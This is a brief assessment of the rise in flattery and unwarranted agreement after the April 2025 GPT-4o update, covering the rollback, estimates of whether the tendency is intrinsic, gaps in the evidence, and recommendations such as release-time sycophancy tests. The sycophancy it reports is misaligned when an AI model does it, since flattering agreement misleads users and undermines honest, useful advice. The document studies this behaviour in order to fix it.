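As of 5 December 2026, we have very high confidence that the increase in flattery after the GPT-4o update of 24–25 April 2025 was a defect fixable by changing the system prompt and rolling back the update. OpenAI restored the previous version within days, and the increase went away. We don't know which training change caused it, because OpenAI has not reported retraining the model with each change removed. The tendency to flatter that remained after the rollback is probably fixable through post-training, including new rewards,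 without a new architecture. We would count it as fixed if unwarranted agreement occurred in no more than 1% of conversations that invite it, with no loss of accuracy or useful advice. OpenAI's later training cut its sycophancy score by about two thirds, and another company's model failed on 0.18% of one benchmark, but nearly every assistant tested has the tendency, and a short user profile makes it worse. We put the probability that the tendency is intrinsic at about 25% (plausible range 15% to 45%) if post-training can change the rewards, and at about 80% if it can't. We still lack a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version, a comparison of model sizes with identical training, and a measure of how much the later training reduced helpfulness. We recommend keeping the rollback, adding a sycophancy test to the release checks, and training against the remaining tendency. We also recommend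 repeating the tests, with new wordings and with user profiles, whenever the model, its rewards or its memory feature changes.
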